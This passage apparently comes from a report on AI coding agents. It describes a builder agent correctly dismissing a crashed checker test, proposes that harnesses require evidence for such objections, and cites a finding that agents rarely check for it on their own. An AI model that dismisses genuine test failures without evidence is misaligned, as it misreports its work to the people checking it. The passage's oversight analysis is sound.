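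The builder was sometimes right to dismiss a failure. In one run it explained that the checker's tests had crashed because the software had called them without their inputs, and it left its correct code alone. A harness could allow such objections but require evidence for them, such as the result of running the same test on the code before the agent's edits. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely make that comparison on their own.
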